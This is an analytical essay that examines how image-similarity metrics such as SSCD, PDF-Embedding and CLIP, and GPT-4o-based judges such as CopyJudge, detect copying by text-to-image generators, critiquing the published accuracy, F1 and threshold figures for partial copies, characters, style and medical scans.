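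The paper also shows some false matches, in which the two pictures share only grass, a helmet or a general theme. Pairs at the same high level can also differ widely in how much visual material they share. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) measures how much of one picture's visual material reappears in another, and reports values from 0.04 to 0.93 for pairs that PDF-Embedding puts at level 5.

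### SSCD on the closest copies

Pizzi and colleagues built SSCD to recognise edited copies of a picture, so testing it on six levels of resemblance may be unfair. A simple calculation partly supports this objection. A detector that gave 1 to every level-5 pair and 0 to all others would identify total replication perfectly, but with D-Rep's mix of levels, its correlation with the labels would be only 48%.

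SSCD's scores at level 5 are more informative. Wang and colleagues collected 100 pairs at the highest level for each of seven generators and averaged each metric's scores:

| Metric | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Range across the other six generators |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 0.116 | 0.166–0.303 |
| CLIP | 0.646 | 0.665–0.735 |
| GPT-4V | 0.661 | 0.655–0.747 |
| DINOv2 | 0.766 | 0.529–0.751 |
| PDF-Embedding | 0.831 | 0.794–0.826 |

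Every pair in this comparison involves copying, so a program that always answered 1 would come first. CLIP's high average is therefore not very impressive. CLIP scores level 0 pairs between 0.38 and 0.78 in the researchers' published examples.

SSCD's low average of 0.116 is harder to justify. If none of its scores are negative, at most 23 of the 100 Stable Diffusion pairs that people called total replication can score above 0.5, because 24 such scores would bring the average above 0.116. A filter with the usual threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss at least 77% of these pairs. A lower threshold would catch more of them but might not separate them from level-0 pairs, since SSCD averages about 0.09 on both the four level-5 pairs and the four level-0 pairs printed as examples.

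This affects the copying rates estimated with SSCD. The earlier correction of the 2023 figure gave a true copying rate of 1.8%, based on a specificity of 99.9% and the assumption that SSCD detects 60% of copies. If SSCD detects only 23%, the same formula gives 4.8%, provided that D-Rep's level 5 is the right definition of a copy.

Level 5 of D-Rep contains about 2,800 pairs, or 7% of pairs matched by their text. The 2023 study *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* found only about 100 near-exact reproductions from 350,000 captions whose pictures were heavily repeated in the training data. Unless D-Rep's prompts were extraordinarily good at triggering memorisation, most of its level-5 pairs are redrawn versions that people found very close. SSCD does fail on these pairs, but that is weak evidence of how it performs on pictures that match almost pixel for pixel.

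The evidence for SSCD is better there. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, used SSCD to remove near-duplicates after a simpler method based on coarse image patterns had already removed many. SSCD removed another 5.22 million images. Pairs with high scores were near-duplicates, while those with low scores were only related, such as different photographs of the same scene. The paper gives no error rate based on human labels.

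They also found false positives among pictures made from templates. Two bar charts with unrelated data, or two quotations printed beside the same portrait, could score above 0.9. Whether matching the two quotations is an error depends on the purpose. Someone removing duplicates may want to keep both, but the photographer who took the portrait would have good reason to say it was copied.

### What a program with one answer would score

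A filter's output is yes or no, so some researchers have grouped D-Rep's levels into two classes and reported accuracy and F1. These figures are easier to interpret when compared with the scores of a program that ignores the images.

Let p be the share of pairs that count as copies. A program that calls every pair a copy is right about all the copies and wrong about everything else. Its accuracy and precision are both p and its recall is 1, which gives:

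F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If levels 4 and 5 count as copies, p is 24.55% across all of D-Rep. The test split may differ a little. Of the first 100 rows on the D-Rep dataset page, which appear to come from that split, 26 are at level 4 or 5. A sample of 100 rows is too small to fix the share precisely, but this count is consistent with about 27%. If the share is 27%, always answering "copy" would give 27% accuracy and an F1 of just over 42%, and always answering "not a copy" would give 73% accuracy and an F1 of 0.

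The 2025 paper that introduced CopyJudge, a method that uses vision-language models to identify infringement, tested several fixed metrics on D-Rep. L2 (a pixel distance), LPIPS and RLCP (a measure from work on training generators not to copy) all scored close to 27% accuracy and 42% F1, so at the thresholds used they hardly separated copies from other pairs.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, a paper on reducing copyright risks, report the same pattern on a dataset that appears to be D-Rep. Their figures can be checked without knowing p. If a metric's accuracy is a, and TP is the share of all pairs that it correctly flags as copies, then:

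F1 = 2TP / (2TP + 1 − a)

TP can't be larger than a, so F1 can't be higher than 2a/(1 + a). A metric reaches this limit only if it never correctly labels a pair as not copied.

| Metric | Accuracy | F1 | Highest possible F1 at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 28.6% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| LPIPS | 29.8% | 46.1% | 45.9% |
| SSCD | 43.1% | 50.1% | 60.2% |

L2 and LPIPS are at the limit, apart from small discrepancies that may come from rounding or averaging, so they flagged almost every pair. SSCD did only somewhat better. Solving the formula for TP shows that the copies it flagged were about 29% of all pairs, and the pairs it correctly cleared were about 14%. Since around 70% of the pairs weren't copies, SSCD cleared only about a fifth of those.

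SSCD's threshold must have been far below 0.5 for it to flag so many pairs in D-Rep. So the same metric can miss most copies in one paper and flag most of the pairs that aren't copies in another.

Tuning a threshold for F1 could produce this pattern. Suppose a metric flags a random share q of the pairs. Its precision is p, the share of all pairs labelled as copies, and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q. With p at 27%, flagging half of the pairs gives an F1 of 35%, and flagging all of them gives just over 42%. The best F1 therefore comes from flagging every pair, whereas the best accuracy, 73%, comes from flagging none.

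A score of 27% or 29% therefore shows that a metric and its threshold together work badly on these pairs. The metric itself could still be informative, since LPIPS could rank copies somewhat above other pairs even if its threshold flags every pair as a copy. Researchers could distinguish a poor metric from a poor threshold by reporting how well the metric ranks the pairs, along with the results of always answering "copy" and always answering "not a copy". They should also choose thresholds on D-Rep's 36,000 training pairs and report results only on the test pairs.

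### Cartoon characters and artworks

The CopyJudge paper also tested metrics on pictures of cartoon characters and on artworks. SSCD classified 90% of the artwork pairs correctly but only 58% of the cartoon pairs. If half of the cartoon pairs were copies, random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The two sets contain only 120 pairs in total. If each has 60, SSCD's accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95% on artworks and 46% to 70% on cartoons. The gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance, but both estimates are imprecise. Pairs that show the same character are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

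The average accuracy over both sets would be 74%, which is not representative of either. It would also change with the number of cartoons in the test, so a developer who wants to filter pictures of characters should not rely on a single accuracy figure for copying in general.

### ADMCD and its 25 near-exact copies

SSCD should be best at detecting near-exact copies, but these are hard to collect. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) assembled about 1,200 pairs to test a new detector called ADMCD in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*. Only about 25 of the pairs are near-exact copies, while around 200 are "style" copies and 1,000 are not copies.

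ADMCD computes three embeddings of each picture, for its local details, its overall content and its texture. A small network combines them into one, and ADMCD flags a pair of pictures if the cosine similarity of their combined embeddings is above 0.938. It distinguishes near-exact copies from style copies by applying a second threshold, 0.970, to a weighted average of the three separate similarities.

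Most of the positives in this test may be pictures that only resemble each other, because Chen and colleagues describe a style copy as a picture with the same overall look as another but different objects or shapes. The negatives are also fairly easy, because each is a randomly chosen picture from the same class. A filter that searches a training set for the closest match will have to handle much harder negatives.

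The thresholds fit this collection closely. The researchers mention a held-out split at one point, but say they found 0.938 by trying values on their 200 copied and 1,000 non-copied pairs and choosing the one with the highest accuracy. Always answering "not a copy" would be right for 83% of those pairs, and missing all 25 near-exact copies would lower accuracy by only two percentage points, so a threshold tuned this way depends mostly on the style copies and the non-copied pairs.

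Even a perfect result on 25 copies would leave a detector's true miss rate quite uncertain. A detector that misses 11% of near-exact copies has about a 5% chance of catching all 25. With so few copies, a difference of one or two between ADMCD and SSCD would also mean very little.

The paper doesn't report such a difference, because it doesn't give SSCD's accuracy on the 1,200 pairs. It compares ADMCD with SSCD, DreamSim, LPIPS and two older measures using individual examples. In one, each method scores the same five candidate matches for a generated picture. ADMCD gives 0.959 to the best and 0.878 to the next, while SSCD gives 0.386 and 0.352. Chen and colleagues argue that the wider gap makes a threshold more decisive. That may be true, but only if the wider gap also appears on other pictures. The two methods also use different scales, so a gap of 0.08 doesn't mean the same thing on both.

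In another example, they edited one generated picture in ten ways, such as adding noise, flipping it or covering a tenth of it, and scored each version against the same reference. ADMCD's scores stayed between 0.748 and 0.970, which the researchers present as evidence that it is robust, but only three of the ten are above its threshold of 0.938. SSCD started at 0.680, and two of its ten scores are above 0.5. On this one pair, a filter using either method would have missed the match after most of the edits.

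## Kinds of copying on which metrics and people disagree

Metrics tend to miss partial copies and known characters in new poses. They also tend to flag pictures that share only a style or belong to a type in which everything looks alike. The quality of the evidence for these four errors varies a lot.

### Partial copies

A person can recognise a lighthouse tower copied into a new harbour scene and ignore the rest of the picture. SSCD represents the whole picture with a single list of numbers, so everything around the tower also affects the score.

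A simplified calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the embedding of a composite picture is a weighted average of the embeddings of the two pictures it came from, and those two have a similarity of zero. If a is the share of the composite that came from the source, its similarity to the source is:

s = a / √(a² + (1 − a)²)

A picture that is half copied scores 0.71, one that is a quarter copied scores 0.32, and one that is a tenth copied scores 0.11. About 37% of a picture would have to be copied for it to reach the common threshold of 0.5.

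A controlled test in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* gave broadly similar numbers, although real networks don't average pictures this neatly. The test used 100 famous still images, such as paintings and album covers, each divided into a grid of 16 patches. The researchers made half-copies by putting the top, bottom, left or right half of one image into another. For quarter-copies, they inserted blocks of patches at random places. They made ten composites per image in each condition and averaged the scores for each image. The table shows the overall averages, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

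| Share copied | Visual reuse | SSCD | PDF-Embedding level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 0.95 (0.94–0.98) | 4.7 (4–5) |
| Half | 0.51 | 0.63 (0.41–0.71) | 2.9 (0–4) |
| A quarter | 0.27 | 0.22 (0.16–0.48) | 1.4 (0–3) |
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 (0.00–0.11) | 1.0 (0–2) |

Visual reuse, the researchers' own measure, is the share of patches in the new picture that closely match a patch anywhere in the source. A patch counts as reused if its cosine similarity to the most similar source patch is above 0.6. A copied tower that fills four of the 16 patches therefore adds 0.25 to the score wherever it appears, and new scenery around it doesn't reduce that amount.

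With a threshold of 0.5, SSCD would miss the typical quarter-copy. But its lowest score for quarter-copies is above its highest for unrelated pairs, so it responds to the copied material. A much lower threshold would catch these copies in this small test, but would probably return many false matches in a search of millions of pictures. PDF-Embedding does worse. Its average for quarter-copies is less than half a level above its average for unrelated pairs, and the ranges overlap.

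The test favours visual reuse because the researchers pasted in patches, which the measure counts. They also pasted exact pixels, whereas a generator would redraw the tower. Some of the SSCD figures look slightly off. An image's cosine similarity with itself should be 1, not 0.95, and the reported standard deviation for half-copies, 0.15, is larger than their average and range allow. The general pattern is probably right, but small differences between the numbers don't mean much.

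The researchers didn't ask people about the composites, but they did ask them to rate 1,000 pairs of famous images and generated versions for how much visual content the new picture reused. Three people rated each pair. The rank correlation between their ratings and the visual reuse measure was 0.71 overall and only 0.35 for pairs with intermediate reuse, which are most like partial copies. Correlations usually drop somewhat within a narrower range of scores, but they were 0.68 for low reuse and 0.84 for high reuse, so people and the measure do seem to agree less on intermediate pairs.

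The same study explains why visual reuse at PDF-Embedding's top level ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. PDF-Embedding predicts overall resemblance, and a generator can redraw a composition without reusing its details. For example, PDF-Embedding gave a high level to Stable Diffusion 3's versions of *Napoleon Crossing the Alps* because they kept the painting's arrangement, although the perspective, details and style varied and few patches matched. It gave a low level to some pictures that were easy to recognise, including SDXL's versions of *American Gothic*.

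The high level may still be right even though reuse was low. If the Napoleon painting were still in copyright, a court might treat its composition as protected expression, and many people would call the redrawn version a copy. For still images, average reuse also rose with every level, from 0.04 at level 0 to 0.49 at level 5. PDF-Embedding's levels therefore track average reuse, but they poorly predict how much any one picture has reused.

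### Known characters in new poses

People can recognise a cartoon character from a hat, a face and a few colours, whatever the pose or background. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) argues that, for a generator, characters are more like general concepts than single images, because the training data shows them in many poses and sizes. Removing duplicate images from the training data therefore doesn't stop a generator from drawing the characters. A Chinese court has already held an image service legally liable for generating Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

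A search for the closest training image also has trouble, because a character copied in a new pose may have no close match. SSCD's training makes this worse by pushing apart any two pictures that aren't edits of the same original. Two official drawings of one character in different poses could score low against each other, so a generated drawing in a third pose is unlikely to score high against either.

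Studies in which people judge characters support this, but they give little idea of how often metrics miss a copied character. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used human evaluators and made sure they knew every character and had seen it in different poses. The researchers chose people partly because, according to earlier work, distance metrics produce false negatives even in some obvious cases of infringement, but that claim is about examples and doesn't give a miss rate.

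In *CopyJudge* (2025), SSCD classified 58% of cartoon pairs correctly, compared with 90% of artwork pairs. Half of the pairs were copies, because the researchers hand-picked one infringing and one non-infringing image for each item and generator. SSCD's 42% error rate on cartoons means it could have missed anywhere from none of the copied characters, if every error was a false alarm, to 84% of them, if every error was a missed copy. The way SSCD works suggests that misses were common, but accuracy alone can't show this. Hand-picked examples are also likely to be clearer than a filter's usual cases, so accuracy in practice could be even lower.

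An embedding that groups pictures by subject should be better at this. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, a generated picture counted as recognisable if its CLIP similarity to the famous image was above 0.7, and this rule matched the majority of raters on 91% of pairs. However, the reported precision and recall imply that always answering "yes" would have matched them on about 81%. The pairs were based on paintings, album covers and photographs, so the result may not carry over to characters. CLIP could also make the opposite mistake there and match a generic plumber in a red cap to a famous one.

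Someone who has never seen a character has no reason to think that an image of it was copied. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 generators on 201 characters, celebrities and logos. They deliberately included less famous ones, which users might generate and publish without noticing. A vision-language model judged that all 14 generators produced recognisable examples, though Hoag and colleagues stress that this is not the legal test of substantial similarity. A study that uses people to label characters should therefore check that they know the characters. Otherwise, some of the disagreement between raters will reflect differences in which characters they know.

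### Shared style

People who know an artist may feel that a generated picture imitates that artist even if it contains nothing recognisable from a particular work. A metric based on colour and texture may also give the picture a high similarity score.

Some metrics are designed to do this. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Copyright Infringement Unlearning from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat an artist's style as something copyright should protect, which US law does not do. Their metric multiplies a distance in content, based on CLIP, by a distance in style, based on patterns in another network's features:

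C = 1 − (m / 49)²

Here m is the product of the two distances, with values below 1 set to 1 and values above 50 set to 50. One very small distance is therefore enough to make a pair look like infringement. If a picture has a content distance of 10 from an artist's work but a style distance of only 0.1, m is 1 and C is above 0.999, almost the highest possible score, although the two pictures may show completely different things. By comparison, distances of 5 and 8 give an m of 40 and a C of 0.33.

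Ma and colleagues found that the content part of their score missed some differences when used alone, and that the style part alone was too sensitive to some. They report that the combined score was fairly consistent with 119 human evaluations of 100 sets of images. But agreement about similarity is weak evidence about copying, especially if the raters also counted a shared style as similarity.

Artists can see much less resemblance between a pastiche and their own work than a texture metric indicates. For *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve artists for three works each and had ChatGPT make two pastiches of every work. The prompt asked for the artist's spirit, technique and style, but a different composition and concept. The artists graded how far they recognised their own artistic language in the results, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and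 gave an average of 3.58.

Dinu and colleagues also used five networks to measure the distance between each original and its pastiches. The average distance was 0.063 for a measure of colour and texture, 0.197 for CLIP, 0.463 for DINOv2 and 0.674 for VGG19, an older object-recognition network. They conclude that ChatGPT reproduced colour and texture well but largely failed to reproduce composition.

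There are two problems with this conclusion. ChatGPT had instructions to change the composition, so a large distance in composition may just mean that it followed them. Distances from different networks are also not on the same scale. The colour and texture distances varied very little between pairs, so 0.063 might be a normal distance between any two contemporary artworks. Comparing each original with works by the other eleven artists would test this.

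Dinu and colleagues converted the artists' average grade into a distance by dividing it by 10 and subtracting the result from 1. They note that this gives 0.642, almost the same as VGG19's 0.648 for the first set of pastiches. Since the scale started at 1, it would be more natural to make a grade of 1 a distance of 1 and a grade of 10 a distance of 0, which gives 0.71. In any case, two averages can match even if the artists and the network disagree about every picture.

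The study shows that artists often didn't recognise their style in pictures made to imitate it. But artists may be unusually strict judges of their own work, and members of the public who know an artist by a few obvious features might give higher grades.

Metrics also disagree with one another about how close AI art is to human art. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, compared whole collections of pictures using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

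MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(h, g)

Here h and h′ are embeddings of two human artworks, g and g′ are embeddings of two generated ones, and k is a similarity score that falls as two embeddings move apart. If pictures from the same source have an average similarity of 0.7 and pictures from different sources 0.6, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.2. If the two collections are alike, the result should be close to zero.

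Across ten artistic styles, the average difference between human art and Stable Diffusion's output was 0.235 with CLIP and 0.145 with DreamSim. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that DreamSim's figure is lower because its developers fitted it to human judgements, so it gives less weight to differences that people ignore. This is plausible, but processing also affects the figure. In another analysis in the same paper, which first compressed the CLIP embeddings, the average for the same comparison was 0.837. A litigant could therefore make AI art look close to human art or far from it by choosing the network and the processing.

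This measure is also poor at detecting individual copies, because the averages would hardly change if a generator copied one painting in every hundred outputs and drew the other 99 afresh. Mukherjee and Chang therefore compared 2,500 outputs from each of two generators with 2,500 human artworks. They set each metric's threshold so that it would flag only 1% of the human works as too close to another human work in the same style. CLIP flagged nothing, LPIPS flagged six pictures, and SSIM, an older measure of structure, flagged one.

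All seven were false alarms. LPIPS matched five generated pictures of different subjects to a religious scene by Correggio, apparently because they shared its warm colours and soft textures. These examples are direct evidence that a shared style can produce a false match, but six in 2,500 is a low rate. The comparison set was much smaller than the generators' training data, so the comparison could have missed real copies.

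CLIP is less sensitive to style than the texture measures. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* by Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), the best version of CLIP picked the right style for a National Gallery of Art work 45.7% of the time, and it often placed works with the same subject close together even when their styles differed. CLIP's scores for how well AI paintings followed their prompts had a correlation of around 0.4 with people's ratings, compared with around 0.7 between people. This test measured how well pictures matched text, so it doesn't show how well CLIP detects copying, but it is a reason not to treat CLIP as a stand-in for people's judgement of art.

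### Pictures that are alike by nature

Pictures of two clear skies, or of two healthy brains from the same angle, look alike even when neither is a copy of the other. Most of the features a general-purpose network extracts from such pictures are common to the whole type, so few of them distinguish one picture from another.

Suppose every embedding of a brain scan has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and an individual part at right angles to it. If the shared part has length c and the individual parts of two scans are at right angles to each other, the scans' similarity is c². If c is 0.9, two scans from different patients score 0.81, well above the usual threshold. If c is 0.4 for street scenes, two unrelated streets score 0.16. The high scores that led researchers to use a threshold of 0.85 for embryo pictures can be understood the same way.

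People who know a subject can look past the features its images have in common. A specialist can compare the folds of two brains, while someone without training may see two identical grey ovals. In medicine, fine anatomical detail matters for privacy because it can identify a patient, and a generator that reproduces it may reveal somebody's scan.

Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, tested several methods on 13,170 pairs of real and generated brain scans. Three experts had labelled each pair as different, similar or duplicate. A measure based on SSCD found all the duplicates, but it recognised only 28% of the different pairs as different. On a second set of 8,000 pairs of chest X-rays, it recognised 5% of the different pairs. It was correct for 29% of the brain scan pairs and 11% of the X-ray pairs that it called duplicates.

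A different threshold would help in some cases. The researchers also calculated how well each method's scores separate the three labels regardless of threshold, on a scale from −1 to 1. SSCD got 0.06 for brain scans, so its scores barely separated the labels. It got 0.28 for X-rays, which suggests that much of the error there came from the threshold. Other methods failed in the opposite direction. One that used a medical version of CLIP correctly labelled more than 99.9% of the different brain scans as different but missed every duplicate.

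The expert labels may not be fully independent of the metrics, though. When the images were perfectly aligned, SSIM matched the labels with an average F1 of 99.98%. People seldom agree with one another that closely, so the experts may have seen SSIM scores or used very similar criteria. Even so, the labelling alone is unlikely to explain an error as large as the one on X-rays.

### Errors by kind of case

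The table shows the usual direction of error. A different threshold can reverse it, and a style metric and SSCD may disagree about the same pair.

| Kind of case | Human verdict | Usual metric error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial copy | Probably a copy, if the viewer recognises the copied part | SSCD and PDF-Embedding score it too low | Good for the metrics, from a controlled test; weak for people, who didn't rate the composites |
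| Known character in a new pose | A copy, if the viewer knows the character | SSCD and LPIPS miss it | Moderate: a clear reason to expect misses, but small tests and no firm miss rate |
| Shared style | Divided: some see imitation, while artists may not recognise their own style | Colour and texture metrics flag it | Weak: grades from twelve artists and a handful of confirmed false alarms |
| Alike by nature | Not a copy, according to specialists | SSCD flags it at ordinary thresholds | Fairly strong for medical scans, with some doubt about the labels; mostly examples for plain textures |

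## Vision-language models as judges of copying

No single adjustment to a metric would correct all four of these errors. A version of SSCD that responded more strongly to a copied tower or a familiar character would probably also respond more strongly to pictures that are merely alike. Judging copying requires deciding which similarities matter, and training an embedding fixes that decision for every pair it later compares.

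A vision-language model takes written instructions, so researchers can tell it what to count as copying. For example, they could tell it to ignore style but count a copied character in any pose. It can also give reasons, which a person can check against the pictures. One such model, GPT-4V, matched D-Rep's labels better than the other publicly available models.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V a list of protected characters and asked whether a generated image infringed the rights in any of them. This method doesn't match the image against a reference picture, so it can work even when the character is in a new pose. But it can only find listed characters that the model recognizes, so it can't be used to check whether a picture of a lighthouse was copied from an obscure photograph. *CopyJudge* compares two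 images instead.

### How CopyJudge works

CopyJudge is based on a test that American courts have used for software. The court breaks the works into parts, sets aside the parts that copyright doesn't protect, and compares the rest. In CopyJudge, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) carries out each step with a different prompt.

Suppose the pair is the lighthouse photograph and a generated picture with the same tower and rock but a calm sea. In response to the first prompt, the model describes each picture's composition, themes, colours, textures and distinctive elements. For the photograph, it might list a white tower at the right edge, a black rock shaped like a boot, a breaking wave and a grey palette.

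The second prompt is used to identify which of these elements copyright probably doesn't protect, such as generic concepts, common patterns and anything from the public domain. This step should remove the general idea of a lighthouse on a coast but keep the boot-shaped rock and the tower's position.

Three copies of GPT-4o then compare the pictures. Each receives both images, the two filtered descriptions and three human-scored examples from each of D-Rep's six levels. It returns a similarity score and a confidence, both from 0 to 1, and a reason. For the lighthouses, the three scores might be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6.

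Next comes what the developers call a debate. Each copy receives the scores, confidences and reasons of the other two and can revise its own score. The debate ends after five rounds at most, or earlier if every pair of scores satisfies:

|sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ α

With α at 0.1, the first-round scores are too far apart, since 0.8 and 0.5 differ by 0.3. If the second round gives 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65, the debate stops. Another copy of the model then reads the scores and the reasons for them and gives a final score, such as 0.67. CopyJudge declares infringement if this score is above a threshold.

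One real example from CopyJudge's developers shows what the filtering is for. Both pictures contain a muscular character with green skin, and people labelled the pair as not infringing. CopyJudge gave the pair a score of 0.37, with the explanation that such characters are "a common trope in fantasy and superhero genres" and that the clothing, accessories and style differ.

### Results on D-Rep

The CopyJudge paper counted D-Rep's levels 4 and 5 as copies. CopyJudge reached an accuracy of 75.67% and an F1 of 51.04%. Its accuracy is less than three percentage points higher than that of always answering "not a copy", which would be right about 73% of the time.

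Accuracy understates CopyJudge's advantage over a program that always answers "not a copy", because that program never finds a copy. If 27% of the pairs are copies, CopyJudge's accuracy and F1 imply that in every 1,000 pairs it catches about 127 of the 270 copies, fewer than half, and wrongly flags about 100 of the 730 other pairs. Cohen's kappa is then about 0.35, compared with 0 for the constant answer, so the agreement is modest but better than chance.

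PDF-Embedding does better than CopyJudge on the same pairs, with 79.90% accuracy and an F1 of 57.10%. Per 1,000 pairs, it catches slightly more copies, about 134, and raises only about 65 false alarms. However, it was trained on 36,000 D-Rep pairs, whereas CopyJudge's prompts contain only a handful of labelled examples.

For each method, the developers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. They don't mention choosing it on separate pairs, so the F1 scores may be a little too high. The accuracy scores could be too low, though, since a stricter threshold might have raised them.

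### Characters and artworks

CopyJudge did much better on cartoon characters (91.67%) and artworks (93.33%). With only 60 images in each set, half of them copies, the published accuracy and F1 are enough to recover the exact number of each kind of error:

| Method | Cartoons: copies caught, of 30 | Cartoons: false alarms, of 30 | Artworks: copies caught, of 30 | Artworks: false alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
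| LPIPS | 28 | 24 | 21 | 11 |
| SSCD | 30 | 25 | 28 | 4 |
| PDF-Embedding | 29 | 22 | 23 | 4 |
| CopyJudge | 25 | 0 | 26 | 0 |

SSCD was 58% accurate on cartoons, and these counts show that all of its errors were false alarms. Its threshold was low enough to flag 55 of the 60 images, including every copied character. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it might well have missed many of the copies, but this test doesn't show that.

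CopyJudge judged 55 cartoon images correctly, compared with 37 for PDF-Embedding and 35 for SSCD, a lead too large to be luck. On artworks it beat SSCD by 56 to 54, which is too small a gap to be evidence of a difference.

The sets are too small to give a precise error rate. The 95% confidence interval for CopyJudge's accuracy on cartoons runs from about 82% to 96%, and a judge that wrongly flags nearly 10% of innocent images would have a 5% chance of judging 30 of them without a mistake. The hand-picked images also come from only ten characters, all as famous as Mickey Mouse and Hello Kitty. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise very famous characters in generated pictures. It is much less clear how it would do on an obscure character, or on a doubtful resemblance to a famous one.

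The artworks raise a different problem because at least eight of the ten, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Birth of Venus*, are old enough to be in the public domain. A judge that ignored everything copyright doesn't protect would find no infringement in a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, and the test would count that as an error. So the 93.33% measures how well CopyJudge recognises copying, and is little evidence that it can apply copyright law.

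### What each part adds

The developers also tested versions of CopyJudge with some parts removed. They ran each version five times on 200 random pairs from D-Rep and averaged the results.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 73.70% | 42.44% |
| With debate | 75.00% | 43.48% |
| With description and filtering | 76.50% | 44.79% |
| With human-scored examples | 76.50% | 48.35% |
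| With filtering and debate | 77.50% | 47.62% |
| Full system | 78.50% | 51.70% |

If these pairs have the usual mix of labels, GPT-4o alone is about as accurate as giving the same answer for every pair. The full system gets roughly ten more of the 200 pairs right than GPT-4o alone, catching about four more copies and raising about six fewer false alarms. Its accuracy varied by about two points between runs, and all the runs used the same 200 pairs, so the true gain could be noticeably larger or smaller.

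The human-scored examples raised F1 most. They may have taught the model something about copying, or only where D-Rep's labellers drew the line between levels 3 and 4. Giving the model examples from D-Rep and testing it on pairs from another source would help to distinguish these explanations.

Debate by itself helped least. Three judges who are each right 73.7% of the time would give a correct majority 83% of the time if their errors were independent, but GPT-4o with debate reached only 75%. The comparison is rough because a debate isn't a majority vote, but it suggests that copies of one model mostly make the same mistakes and that debate doesn't correct the mistakes they share.

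Even different models can agree for the wrong reasons. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three vision-language models judged which of two images showed stronger evidence of a given value. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, but their majority agreed with the human majority at a kappa of only 0.15. People called the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the models did so in only 5. The people also agreed little among themselves (kappa 0.30), and values are vaguer than copying. Still, in a debate that stops at consensus, the models' shared habit of picking one image over the other would have counted as a sign that they were right.

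CopyJudge is also slow, averaging 88.7 seconds per pair, compared with 12.3 for a single call to GPT-4o. Comparing one generated image with 12 million training pictures, one after another, would take CopyJudge more than 33 years. Someone who doesn't already have a suspect picture therefore needs to draw up a shortlist with a faster metric, and CopyJudge can't detect copies that the metric misses.

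### Scores and reasons

The reasons CopyJudge gives are probably its biggest practical advantage, since a cosine similarity of 0.6 comes with no explanation for a reviewer to check. But the reasons don't always match the score. In one published failure, people put a pair of pictures of colourful streets at level 1, and CopyJudge gave it 4.0 out of 5. Yet its stated reason was that the pictures probably show a common cultural scene, which makes infringement less likely. A filter that used the score would block an image that a reviewer would clear after reading the reason.

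Confidence doesn't help much either. The four published failures have confidences between 0.80 and 0.90 and the six successes between 0.85 and 0.93.

Some of CopyJudge's failures may occur because it and the human labellers were judging different things. In one pair, both pictures show the same person, but one is a formal portrait and the other has a relaxed pose and different clothes. People chose level 5, while CopyJudge gave 2.0, citing differences in style and composition. Copyright doesn't protect a person's appearance, so a low score could be a sensible legal judgement. But D-Rep's labellers were rating replication and weren't asked to ignore unprotected elements. CopyJudge may therefore disagree with labels like these more often as it gets better at following its legal instructions.

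### Where the claims about false positives and false negatives come from

*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, the December 2025 mitigation paper, used human raters on the grounds that distance metrics produce false negatives and that vision-language models produce false positives, which make mitigations hard to compare. Each claim rests on one earlier study, but the claim about distance metrics has much better support.

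The false positives come from *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 200 images for each of five characters: Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Super Mario. To make the negatives, the researchers often gave a generator a description of the character while steering it away from the character's name. The resulting images share some of the character's features, but human annotators judged that they don't show the character.

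The models detected between 70% and 100% of the infringing images, but their precision ranged from 0.37 to 0.82. GPT-4o mini did best overall. Given labelled examples, its precision ranged from 0.52 for Iron Man to 0.82 for Super Mario.

Precision depends on what share of the images were infringing, which the paper reports ambiguously as a "proportion between positive samples and negative samples" of 0.41 for Spider-Man. If this means that 41% of the images were infringing, GPT-4o mini without examples wrongly flagged about 97% of the non-infringing ones. If it means 41 infringing images for every 100 non-infringing ones, the model wrongly flagged about 57%. The second reading is more likely, because the first makes some of the results impossible. GPT-4o caught every infringing Batman image with a precision of 0.37, but on the first reading, flagging every image would have given a precision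 of 0.51. On the second reading, labelled examples cut GPT-4o mini's false alarm rate on Spider-Man from about 57% to about 30%.

Either way the rate is high, which seems inconsistent with CopyJudge's zero false alarms on cartoons. The negatives probably explain much of the difference, since Xu and colleagues built theirs to be confusing. CopyJudge also had a reference picture and produced a score, so its threshold could be tuned, whereas a yes-or-no answer has no threshold. A filter would have to handle both easy and confusing images, so neither result predicts its false-alarm rate.

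The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini why it had flagged some innocent images. It cited single features, such as a moustache, golden armour or a web-slinging pose. The researchers concluded that the models concentrate on specific features and don't judge the image as a whole. That may be right, but they had asked for "a plausible reason" for identifying the image as a violation. A model can answer by listing whatever features support the verdict, whether or not they led to it.

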